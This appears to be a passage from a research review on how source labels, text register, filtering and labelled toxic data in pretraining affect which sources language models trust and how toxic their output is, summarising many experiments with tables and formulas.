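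TechNews was never the less reliable source, which is a weakness of the design. GPT-3 may have favoured a technology outlet on the subject of chatbots from the start, and the 60% in the last row could reflect this or just chance. Swapping the names would have shown which. But a fixed preference for the name can't explain why the figure rose with reliability.

The experiment also tested only whether the model could recall what a chatbot does. Berglund and colleagues tried a harder version, in which the model had to act as the chatbot that the more reliable source described, but the early results were inconclusive. Someone who relies on a model for dosage advice needs it to both recite the better source's information and apply it in new situations.

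*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a shared explanation for the findings about tags and news sources. Abduction means inferring the explanation that best fits the evidence. On this account, the model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain why other training texts agree with it. The account describes the result of training but not how training produces it, so it is compatible with the explanation based on gradients.

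### Newspaper style against novel style

*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing register, because it varied the style of the text. The researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts about date and place of birth, university, subject and employer. One set appeared in five short biographies in one style, and the other in five in another style. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all the biographies, then compared the probabilities it gave to plain sentences stating each version of a fact.

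| Comparison | Model preferred the first style's fact |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media or novel | 50.2% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |

A model with no preference would score 50%, so the model favoured newspapers and scientific reports over novels and social media, but not strongly. It still preferred newspapers to novels, at 64.8%, when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so it wasn't just matching the style of the test. The preference also varied by type of fact, from 80.1% for birth dates to 55.0% for employers. Three other models also preferred newspaper style to social media style, with scores between 57.2% and 77.3%, and two of them learned from Chinese versions of the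 texts. Larger models in the Pythia family had a stronger preference.

These styles only roughly imitate registers. GPT-4 helped generate 50 templates for each style, and a program filled in the facts. One "novel" opens with "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803", which a novelist would be unlikely to write. Real newspapers and novels also differ in what they discuss, how long they are and whether they name their sources.

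The preference may not reflect trust either, since a date may simply be easier to learn from a plain sentence than from a flowery one. When Li and colleagues trained models on one style at a time, with no conflicting facts, the models learned faster from newspaper and scientific style. The researchers prefer a different explanation, that models favour features of text that tend to go with agreement. In pretraining data, facts in newspapers would usually match facts elsewhere, while facts in novels often wouldn't.

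Li and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling the agreement. They began some biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. For one group of people, they added biographies in a neutral style and varied how often these supported each of two sets of newspapers. For a second group, the training data contained only the two conflicting versions. When the support in the first group was equal, the model had almost no preference in the second. As the support became more one-sided, the model increasingly preferred the facts from the better-supported newspapers.

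This also worked when the sources differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. So the model can learn a preference from a property that many different strings share, as it would have to with register.

The researchers also reversed the preference for newspaper style. When neutral texts supported newspaper-style and novel-style biographies equally often, the preference for newspaper style disappeared. When nine out of ten neutral texts supported the novel-style biographies, the model preferred those. This shows that agreement between texts can change a preference for a style, but not that it created the preference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no pretraining experiment, which would have been too expensive.

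### Agreement is not truth

In all these experiments, a source gained credibility by agreeing with other training text. This helps a model if the majority is right. But if a thousand shops claim that magnesium cures insomnia, another shop that repeats the claim will seem more reliable than a medical journal that rejects it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead models in this way.

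How curators handle copies could therefore affect which sources a model believes. A hundred copies of one press release may have a similar effect in training to a hundred independent confirmations. Deduplication should reduce this effect, although it can't remove reworded copies. None of the teams tested whether a model gives less weight to agreement between sources that copy each other.

### How useless text crowds out facts

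A model can't believe a fact that it never stored, and useless text can greatly reduce how much it stores. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this in *Physics of Language Models* by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person has a gender, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject and an employer. The number of possible combinations is known, so it takes 47.6 bits to specify one person's details. Leaving out the names, the number of bits a model stores per parameter is

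$$R=\frac{N\,(47.6-u)}{P},$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $P$ is the number of parameters and $u$ is the model's average remaining uncertainty about a person, in bits. A model that knows everyone perfectly has $u=0$, and one that only guesses has $u=47.6$. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times in varied wording stored about two bits per parameter, and models that saw each fact 100 times stored about one.

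In the next experiment, only an eighth of the training text was useful. The rest was junk biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom the model saw once or never. The table compares how many useful facts the model stored with how many it stored when trained on 100 views of each fact and no junk.

| Views of each useful fact | Other text | Special token on useful text | Useful facts stored, relative to no junk |
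|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | No | 100% |
| 100 | Junk | No | 5% |
| 300 | Junk | No | 33% |
| 600 | Junk | No | 67% |
| 1,000 | Junk | No | 77% |
| 100 | Junk | Yes | 50% |
| 300 | Junk | Yes | 100% |
| 100 | The same 1,000 people over and over | No | 100% |

At one bit per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of about 2.1 million people. Adding junk to the training data reduces this to about 105,000, and then putting a single special token in front of each useful biography raises it to about 1.05 million. Every useful fact appeared equally often in training in all three cases.

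The last row shows that a lot of other text does no harm by itself. The harm seems to come from facts too rare to learn. The model probably keeps adjusting its parameters to fit facts it will never see again, which damages what it has already stored. The token would let it treat the two kinds of text differently.

Nobody told the model that the token marked useful text. On this basis, Allen-Zhu and Li recommend putting a domain name such as wikipedia.org in front of every page, so that the model can learn for itself which sites are useful. The recommendation goes well beyond their experiment, which had one token and two kinds of text. A web corpus has millions of domains, and many sites mix useful pages with junk. The benefit may also be harder to find on real web pages, as MeCo's similar gains on weak and strong corpora suggest.

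Unlike most junk on the web, the junk in this experiment has the same form as the useful text. Both consist of biographies from the same templates, so without the token the model has to tell them apart by the names. A label might add less for a list of serial numbers, which is easy to recognise from its wording. The junk also wasn't false. Allen-Zhu and Li's token marks facts that the model will see again, which would include many popular myths, while Krasheninnikov and colleagues' reliable tag marks statements that agree with other text.

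A follow-up, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), mixed invented biographies with real web text and found that the amount a model learns from the biographies can jump suddenly as their share of the mix or the model's size increases. If a filter slightly reduces the share of a fact-rich register, the model could therefore miss many facts or almost none, depending on how close the mix is to such a jump. Small trial models could also be misleading about what a larger one would learn.

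### Training a model to cite its sources

A model could also report where it learned something and let the reader judge whether to trust the source. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to do this without searching for documents. They wrote 100,000 artificial documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from the first three letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

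The model first continued pretraining on all the documents with their identifiers. It then trained on answering questions about only half of the documents and citing the right one. The test questions were about the other half, so the model had to connect facts and identifiers that it had seen together only in pretraining.

Citation accuracy depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model could rarely cite the right document. When it came after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those answers. Without identifiers, it answered 80.9% correctly. Khalifa and colleagues think an identifier at the end becomes linked to the whole document, while a question concerns one fact.

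Putting the identifiers at the start also made the model much worse at answering questions, probably because it was trained on text that began with an identifier and the questions didn't. MeCo had a similar problem without its cooldown. The two uses of a source label may conflict, because a label seems to influence belief best when it comes before a statement, but a model that has to name the source needs practice producing the label afterward.

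Repeating the identifier increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another method added less text by putting the identifier only at the end of each document. It trained the model to follow its answer with the rest of the document and then the identifier. This also let the model cite documents it hadn't practised on and harmed its general predictions less, but it made every answer longer.

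The identifiers contained parts of surnames, so the model might have guessed them from the name in the question. Khalifa and colleagues compared the model's ten best guesses for pairs of questions about different people with the same surname. The two lists had an average overlap of 0.08, where 1 means identical. With random eight-digit identifiers, the model still cited the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers. It needed to see each document several times with the sentences in a different order. Repeating the facts in other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

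Every fact in this experiment appeared in exactly one document, so the model never had to choose between sources. On the web, the claim that magnesium helps people sleep appears on thousands of pages, and a citation to one of them wouldn't show that the model had weighed the others. An arbitrary identifier also doesn't show the reader what kind of text it refers to, although a web address or a register label could.

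To reduce the overhead, Khalifa and colleagues suggest giving identifiers only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. The model could then not cite a source for claims it learned from forums or advertisements, which are the claims whose sources readers most need to know.

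## Do current models weigh sources well when they answer?

Chat assistants often search the web before they answer, so besides any trust in sources learned in training, they have to weigh pages whose publisher is visible. Released models can roughly identify which news outlets are reliable, but most of those tested on real outlets make little use of this unless prompted to.

### Real outlets and invented figures

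In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as how many pupils Haiti had per teacher in 1984. After each answer, they told the model that a real news outlet had given a figure and asked what it thought now. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 outlets covered every combination of high or low reliability with high, medium or low popularity. The reliability scores came from earlier research that merged several sets of news site ratings.

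Suppose a model first answers 40, then hears that a well-regarded newspaper said 80 and moves to 60. If the same claim from a hoax site also moves it to 60, the model has ignored the source. In symbols, the shift is

$$\Delta=|a_2-a_1|,$$

where $a_1$ is the first answer and $a_2$ the second. Source discernment is the rank correlation between $\Delta$ and the outlet's reliability score. It is 1 if a more reliable outlet always produces a larger shift, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

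Over nearly 670,000 trials, source discernment ranged from 0.02 to 0.06, depending on the model. This measure is imperfect because shifts are naturally larger on questions whose answers run into the millions, so the researchers also compared trials with the same question and multiplier. In those comparisons, the more reliable outlet produced the larger shift 51% or 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if models ignored the source. Shifts correlated more strongly with an outlet's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), though both correlations are tiny.

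Newer and larger models were no better overall at weighing sources. GPT-4o scored about 0.06, while the newer GPT-5 and its smaller version both scored 0.03. The newer models improved at a related skill, adjusting their answers more when a claim was closer to the truth than their first answer, with GPT-5 scoring 0.22 and GPT-4o 0.08. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model spot an implausible number, while judging an outlet requires specific knowledge that training may not provide.

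The models may have reasonably ignored the outlets if they took the claim for hearsay from the user. To check this, the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that they had searched the web and found the claim there, but source discernment did not change. It is harder to answer the objection that an outlet's overall score may be a poor guide to whether it would get a Haitian school statistic right. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has reliability scores for each combination of source and subject.

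### Knowing which source is better, and using it

A model could fail this test because it rates outlets inaccurately or because its answers don't reflect its ratings. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted the model to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to change its answer more for reliable outlets. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the external scores, so they were partly accurate but contained many errors.

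With this prompt, the correlation between shift and reliability was 0.09 using the external scores and 0.46 using the models' own ratings. The researchers conclude that models also fail to apply their ratings fully, since 0.46 is far below 1. This probably overstates the failure, because the size of a shift also depends on how far the claim was from the first answer, so even a model that followed its ratings perfectly would fall short of 1.

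Asking models for a rating first improved source discernment. A prompt that described the task as combining old and new evidence also improved it, but made models abandon correct answers too readily. Telling models to first check whether their original answer was correct helped them keep correct answers, and step-by-step reasoning improved two measures of how well they responded to a claim's accuracy.

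More recent models differ greatly in how much they use a source's record of accuracy when the prompt includes it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote scenarios in which two sources contradicted each other and the prompt included how often each had been right before. They then swapped the records and measured how often the model's choice changed with them. In separate prompts, they asked which source had the better record. They also varied whether several reports came from separate observations or repeated the same one.

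| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of independent reports (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100 | 88 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 73 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99 | 33 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 6 | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 0 | 0 |

All six models could tell which source had been right more often. GPT-6 Sol always followed that source, while Qwen3.8-27B ignored the record. The researchers set no right answer for these choices, but ignoring a better record seems hard to justify when everything else is equal. GPT-5.4 gave much more weight to independent reports than to repetitions, while GPT-6 Sol treated the two almost the same, so widely copied text might persuade GPT-6 Sol more than it should.

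These habits can change with the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models an explicit principle for weighing evidence, swapping the records had a larger effect than when the prompt only set out the same evidence in a structured record. The difference was 39 points in one model and 47 in the other.

Some models also give weight to a source that deserves none. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* compares models with an ideal reasoner on questions with four possible answers. If a source is right with probability $r$ and its errors are spread evenly over the other three answers, its hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

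$$\log\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}=\log\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At $r=25\%$ the source is no better than guessing, and the formula gives zero. Below 25%, a hint should make the answer it suggests less likely. The two models that followed hints even at 0%, from the Qwen and Gemma families, also followed them at 25%.

Guan found that models used track records more selectively. The prompts described a village where one man's forecasts of the river level had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and another's in 10. Six models gave the better forecaster's new forecasts 16 to 41 points more credence on a 100-point scale. Five of them also trusted him more when he gave a natural cause for a local event, such as a summer fever, but hardly more when he gave spirits as the cause. This seems sensible, since people also limit their trust to a speaker's field.

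### The same story under another name

Reputation matters much more when a model has to choose between two texts. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of short news stories about the same event, both written by a language model with equivalent content. They attached different outlets' names to the stories, balanced the order, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly.

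Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the near-zero source discernment that Ashkinaze and colleagues found. In Khan and colleagues' test, the name was the only important difference between the stories, and the models always gave their most likely answer, so even a slight leaning could decide every choice. In the test with numbers, the model's own answer and the size of the claim could also affect its response.

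The preference also showed when the texts differed. Khan and colleagues took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that presents a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each event, and asked models to pick the best of the three. Swapping the outlets' names without changing the articles noticeably shifted the models' choices. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when those outlets' names appeared on right-leaning articles. Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions about outlets did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

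Some of the models' preferences for certain sources were sensible. When choosing between research papers, models picked a paper labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health but 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Other preferences were arbitrary. GPT-4.1 nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its handle on X.

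Models also rank broad types of source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) attributed conflicting facts to governments, newspapers, private individuals and social media users. Overall, models preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to both private individuals and social media users. In the magnesium example, a model with this preference would tend to favor a newspaper's claim over that of a member of the patients' forum, even on whether the tablets upset the stomach.

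### Does the kind of prose matter?

Guan tested wording directly by adapting the experiment in which people rated empty, spiritual-sounding statements as more credible when they came from a scientist. Guan kept the sentence frames but replaced the spiritual vocabulary with physics terms. One new statement, about measuring "the vacuum itself as an interface between entropy and symmetry", is just as meaningless as the original. The table shows how much more credible each model rated the scientist than the spiritual leader on a scale from 1 to 7. A negative number means the model rated the spiritual leader as more credible.

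| Model | Spiritual wording | Physics wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.02 | +0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | −0.92 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.09 | +1.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −4.60 | +0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.92 | −0.46 |

Unlike the human participants, all six models favoured the spiritual leader with the spiritual wording. With the physics wording, four models favoured the scientist. When Guan had each model answer in the role of real participants, four models clearly favoured the spiritual leader with the spiritual wording, and all six favoured the scientist with the physics wording. Most of the change came from lower ratings for the spiritual leader. The models seem to judge whether a speaker suits the register.

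The experiment used only two statements of each kind, and changing the vocabulary also changes the apparent topic, so it can't show whether models respond to register alone. There is also no human data for the physics wording.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, kept the topic fixed and varied how analytical a source sounded. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a quantity such as customer retention, then gave their own estimates. One source disagreed with the rest. It had little influence when it only stated its estimate, but when it added a plausible description of its method, the models moved most of the way towards its estimate.

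Adding statistics increased the pull further, even when the statistics were impossible. In one case, the source reported a rate of about 75% from 2,400 customers with a confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. The usual formula gives a width of

$$2\times1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{2400}}\approx 3.5\ \text{percentage points},$$

almost 60 times as much. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Yet when the models reviewed the claim on its own, each spotted this flaw at least 95% of the time. Technical jargon from the wrong field had almost no effect, so the models were responding to prose that sounded like competent analysis and not to just any difficult words.

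Pradhan and Goley report that even a checklist naming the exact flaws made models rely less on good and bad statistics alike, although in their figures two models' reliance fell more for impossible statistics than for valid ones. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenting source), the checklist lowered GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.22 and on valid ones by 0.04. For Claude Opus 4.5, the drops were 0.39 and 0.18.

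Genre can also lead models to reject true reports. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked four models to label real articles as real or fake from the text alone. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of true entertainment stories fake, compared with 12.1% of true hard news stories, such as those on politics and crime. DeepSeek-V3.2's figures were 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes in either genre.

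To test whether style was the cause, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 entertainment stories as hard news. DeepSeek labeled 10% of the stories fake both before and after the rewrite, while GPT-5.2's share rose from 22% to 32%. This suggests that the labels depend more on subject matter, such as claims about celebrities' private lives, than on style. But the rewriting itself may have affected the results, because earlier research found that fake-news detectors tend to flag text paraphrased by a language model.

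### Where an outlet's name takes effect inside a model

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) looked for source preferences inside vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles that differed only in the newspaper's name at the top and asked the models whether each showed a credible, trustworthy news source. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the log-odds of "yes" over "no" ranged from +6.3 for the *New York Times* to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer*. These log-odds had a correlation of 0.88 with professional ratings, but with only eight outlets the true value is very uncertain.

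The researchers then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One named its sources and cited public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The table shows approximate probabilities of "yes", converted from the model's average log-odds.

| Outlet | Careful wording | Sensational wording |
|---|---|---|
| Four reputable outlets | 99% | 83% |
| Four less reputable outlets | 27% | 1% |

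The news source's name affected credibility judgments about 1.8 times as much as the article's wording. The name outweighed the wording in five of the seven models tested, while page layout outweighed the wording in only one. When the researchers asked whether the article cited specific sources, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers depended on the text and not the name. The model could therefore detect the quality of the sourcing but gave it less weight when judging credibility. However, the main question was about the news source, so relying on the name was partly correct. Asking whether the article's claims were true would be a fairer test.

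Liao and Cao tested where in the model a newspaper's name begins to affect the answer. They gave the model the same page under two newspaper names and copied its internal activity at one layer from one run into the other. If the answer changes, that layer carries information about the newspaper's credibility. Copying had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the model's 28 layers, then began to change the answer at layers 19 to 21. A second model showed the same pattern at about the same relative depth. This identifies where a newspaper's reputation starts to influence the answer, which may not be where the model stores it.

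Weakening the internal signal for credibility reduced the outlet name's advantage over wording by 41%. A one-sentence instruction to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced it by 89%, much more than Khan and colleagues achieved with a similar instruction.

### Which models these results cover

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash; GPT-3.5 Turbo; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, each with its mini version; Mixtral 8x7B; two Qwen2.5 models |
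| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini and nano; two models each from the Llama 3, Phi-4, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families; two small DeepSeek-R1 models |
| Guan | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5; GPT-5; DeepSeek-V3; Qwen3.5-27B; Llama 3.3 70B |
| Pradhan and Goley | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5; GPT-5.4; Qwen 32B; OLMo 3.1 Think |
| Lai | Claude Opus 4.6; GPT-5.2; Gemini 3 Flash; DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Liao and Cao | Two Qwen2.5-VL models; three InternVL3 models; LLaVA-OneVision 7B; SmolVLM 2B |
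| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6 Sol; GPT-5.4; Claude Opus 4.7; Grok 4.3; Kimi K2.6; six Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 models; two InternVL3.5 models |

None of these teams tested the newest models available in December 2026, and the tests with real outlets used especially old ones. GPT-6 Sol responded perfectly to a record stated in the prompt, which suggests that results for GPT-4o may no longer apply. But a stated record is easier for a model to use than a reputation learned in training, and nobody has published results for GPT-6 Sol on real outlets.

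### What this suggests about training text

Most of these models probably learned from text without source labels, although their makers rarely publish the details. Their ratings of news outlets still partly match professional ratings. A model can learn a famous newspaper's reputation without source labels because pages that discuss the newspaper, such as its Wikipedia article or an argument about its coverage, include its name in the text.

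Labels could matter more for small websites that nobody writes about. Without a label, a model may train on hundreds of pages from such a site without learning that they share a source. Popularity has a stronger effect than reliability, which would fit this explanation, but a model could also be treating popularity as a sign of quality.

The amount of text that mentions an outlet does not explain the preferences. Khan and colleagues searched ten public corpora for documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents, but the models ranked it low. CNN and the BBC appeared in few, but the models ranked them high. The counts do not distinguish praise from criticism, and the models' actual training data is not public. The search also did not count the outlets' own articles, which are the pages a source label would mark.

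Later training also shapes these preferences. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model and one of the small DeepSeek models were built from the same base model, so they share their pretraining text. When they chose between matched political news stories, the Llama model's selection rates varied across outlets with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, compared with 4 for the DeepSeek model. Guan suggests that the models' link between speakers and vocabulary could come either from the pretraining corpus or from later training to treat religion respectfully. Comparing base models with their chat versions would help separate the two.

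Better labels might also do little for a model that can already tell which source is more reliable but doesn't use that information. Simple instructions made several models give much more weight to reliability, so those models could already judge it. Training models to weigh sources when they answer may be a more direct remedy than relabelling a corpus.

None of these studies compares models trained with and without source labels. Researchers could give Ashkinaze and colleagues' questions to two models that differ only in this respect, using both famous and obscure outlets. The models would have to be fairly large, because small models have weak source preferences however they are trained. Most published experiments with labels used models with at most eight billion parameters.

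## How do source and quality labels affect safety behaviour?

In small models, labels have usually reduced offensive output more than removing offensive text from the corpus did. Much of that benefit appears only when the prompt starts with the right label, and the wrong label can increase offensive output. There is less evidence on whether labels make models refuse dangerous requests, and almost none on whether they make models honest.

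Suppose someone in the magnesium thread calls Ines an idiot. A corpus builder can remove the insult, keep it unlabelled or keep it with a label. Removal often takes out the whole thread, including the pharmacist's correction. If the thread is kept without a label, the model learns to predict insults as well as corrections. With a label, the model still learns what insults look like, but it also learns to associate them with that label.

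Most of the experiments measure toxicity, which here means text so rude or disrespectful that it might drive people out of a discussion. Automatic classifiers, usually Detoxify or the Perspective API, score it. A polite lie or polite instructions for making a poison wouldn't count as toxic, so a result on toxicity shows little about whether a model is honest or complies with harmful requests.

### Conditional training

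Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared all three treatments. Their labelling method, conditional training, starts by splitting each document into sentences and scoring each sentence with a classifier. A program then puts a special "good" token in front of every sentence that scores well enough and a "bad" token in front of the others. If $R(x^i)$ is the score of sentence $x^i$ and $t$ is the threshold, the token is

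$$c^i=\begin{cases}\text{good} & \text{if } R(x^i)\ge t,\\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The model trains on the whole sequence $c^1,x^1,c^2,x^2,\dots$ in the ordinary way. To get inoffensive text, the user starts the prompt with the good token. Unlike MeCo, this method trains the model to predict the labels too, so the model could write a bad token halfway through an answer and continue with an insult. In the toxicity tests, the researchers prevented this by setting the probability of both tokens to zero during generation (Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, 2024).

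The models were tiny even for 2023, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training text. For comparison, the researchers trained one model on the unmarked text and another on text without the documents with the worst average scores. They repeated the remaining documents in the filtered text so that all models trained for equally long.

Each model then wrote 4,096 short texts without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. Filtering came second both at reducing toxicity and at keeping personal information such as email addresses out of the text, and it beat conditional training at producing tidy Python code. As a rough measure of general ability, the researchers checked how close each model's predictions were to those of GPT-3. On the personal information and Python tasks, filtering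 moved predictions further from GPT-3's than any other method did. Conditional training largely avoided this problem.

The same classifier labelled the training text and graded the results, so a model could score well partly by learning what the classifier misses.

Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts to provoke toxic text, using the most successful prompts from each round as examples for the next. Over ten rounds, the conditionally trained model stayed up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one. However, its toxicity rose with each round and showed no clear sign of levelling off, so the labels made the model harder to provoke but did not make it safe.

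### Removing toxic text or labelling it

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues repeated the comparison at Nvidia with larger models in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023). They split the corpus into 2,000-token samples and scored each with the Perspective API. They counted samples that scored 0.5 or higher as toxic, and only 4.14% did.

One set of models was trained on a corpus in which other text replaced the toxic samples. A second set was trained on a corpus in which many samples began with a number, such as "toxicity: 0.1". For a third set, some samples came with a written instruction or description instead, such as "This is a non-toxic post." About two thirds of the samples in this last corpus had no label, so the models also learned to work without one.

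The researchers had the models generate 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 text openings, then measured the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. Averaged over four models with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters, filtering reduced this share by 17%, while numeric labels reduced it by 54% and written labels by 61% when the prompt included the non-toxic label. At 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were about 20% for filtering and 70% for written labels.

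Most of this improvement depended on including a label in the prompt. Without one, the reduction from written labels fell by 54 percentage points to about 7%, less than filtering achieved. Training with labels had taught the models to separate toxic from non-toxic text, but had barely changed what they wrote by default. Labels may therefore suit a company that can add one to every prompt on its own servers, but they are a poor safeguard in a model that other people download and run, because those users can leave the label out.

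Scores with two decimal places worked much worse as labels than just two fixed values. In the smallest model, they reduced toxicity by 7%, compared with 36% for the fixed values. Fan and colleagues found the opposite for quality scores, where finer labels sped up learning. The two results may be compatible, because a label needs many examples before it can steer a model reliably, and each exact score appears on few texts.

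### A web address as a safety label

Unlike the labels in those experiments, which judge the text, MeCo's labels give only its source, so the model has to learn what kind of text each site publishes. Gao and colleagues tested whether this is enough to reduce toxicity. They generated 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens, either with no prompt or with only the address en.wikipedia.org, and scored them with Detoxify.

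The address lowered the average toxicity of both the standard model and the MeCo model, but it worked better on the MeCo model. The paper charts the scores and describes the reduction as several-fold compared with a standard model without an address.

One weakness of the test is that an address changes the register and subject as well as the tone, and a model writing an encyclopedia entry has little reason to insult anyone. A harder test would have the model continue a heated forum argument with and without the address. Korbak and colleagues' good token has less of this problem because it appears in front of acceptable sentences in every register. A developer who wants a polite forum reply needs a label that separates tone from register.

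### Filtering and the ability to recognise toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the downsides of filtering. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of two corpora, C4 and The Pile. Some versions left out text that the Perspective API rated as toxic. Others left out text that scored badly on a quality classifier like the one Google used for PaLM. The classifier's examples of good text were Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

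Models trained on text without toxic documents wrote less toxic text, but they were worse at recognising toxic text, even after every model was trained further on examples of the recognition tasks. The models that recognised toxic text best were trained on data filtered with an "inverse" filter, which removed the least toxic documents. A company that wants a model to moderate a forum should therefore filter differently from one that wants a model to write for children.

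Toxicity filters also affected performance on questions unrelated to toxicity. The table shows the average change in question-answering test scores for models trained on filtered versions of C4, relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Documents removed | Text remaining | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic | 95% | −0.7 |
| Most toxic | 76% | −2.0 |
| Most toxic | 61% | −2.7 |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7 |
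| Lowest quality | 91% | +2.5 |
| Lowest quality | 73% | +1.2 |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1 |

Longpre and colleagues say the toxicity filters may have lowered scores simply by leaving less text. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing about a quarter of the text with a quality filter raised the average score, while removing a similar amount with a toxicity filter lowered it.

The quality filter also made models more likely to write toxic text. Register probably explains this. Books in The Pile scored high on quality because editors had worked on them, but they also contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. Leaving out the books lowered a combined score for toxic output by 6.2% and the score for recognising toxicity by 1.3%. Leaving out Wikipedia, which made up only about 2% of the corpus, raised toxic output by 4.2%.

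A toxicity score therefore puts a character's swearing in a novel in the same class as an insult aimed at Ines. A register label could distinguish the two, and a model could learn that swearing belongs in some kinds of text. None of these experiments combined a toxicity label with a register label.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Filtering out toxic text makes sense if the base model is the finished product, but chat assistants are trained further. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that this later training works better on a model pretrained on some toxic text. They trained one-billion-parameter models on the same amount of C4 and added increasing amounts of text from the message board 4chan, up to a quarter of the corpus.

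Their reasoning concerns how a model represents concepts internally. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, with length 1, the researchers define its entanglement as

$$E_i=\max_{j\ne i}|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

Entanglement is 0 when a concept has a direction to itself and 1 when it shares its direction completely with another concept. In a toy model, a rare concept became less entangled as the training data included more examples of it. If toxicity is similarly entangled in a model that has seen little of it, suppressing toxicity will damage other abilities too. Probes on the larger models gave this idea some support, detecting toxicity slightly better in a model trained with 4chan text.

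The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One, steering, shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for continuations of 3,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic text.

| Method applied after pretraining | Clean corpus | Corpus with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
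| Request to be respectful in the prompt | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised finetuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model much worse but improved every treated model. The result for preference training matters most in practice because developers commonly use this method, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Steering helped less when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%.

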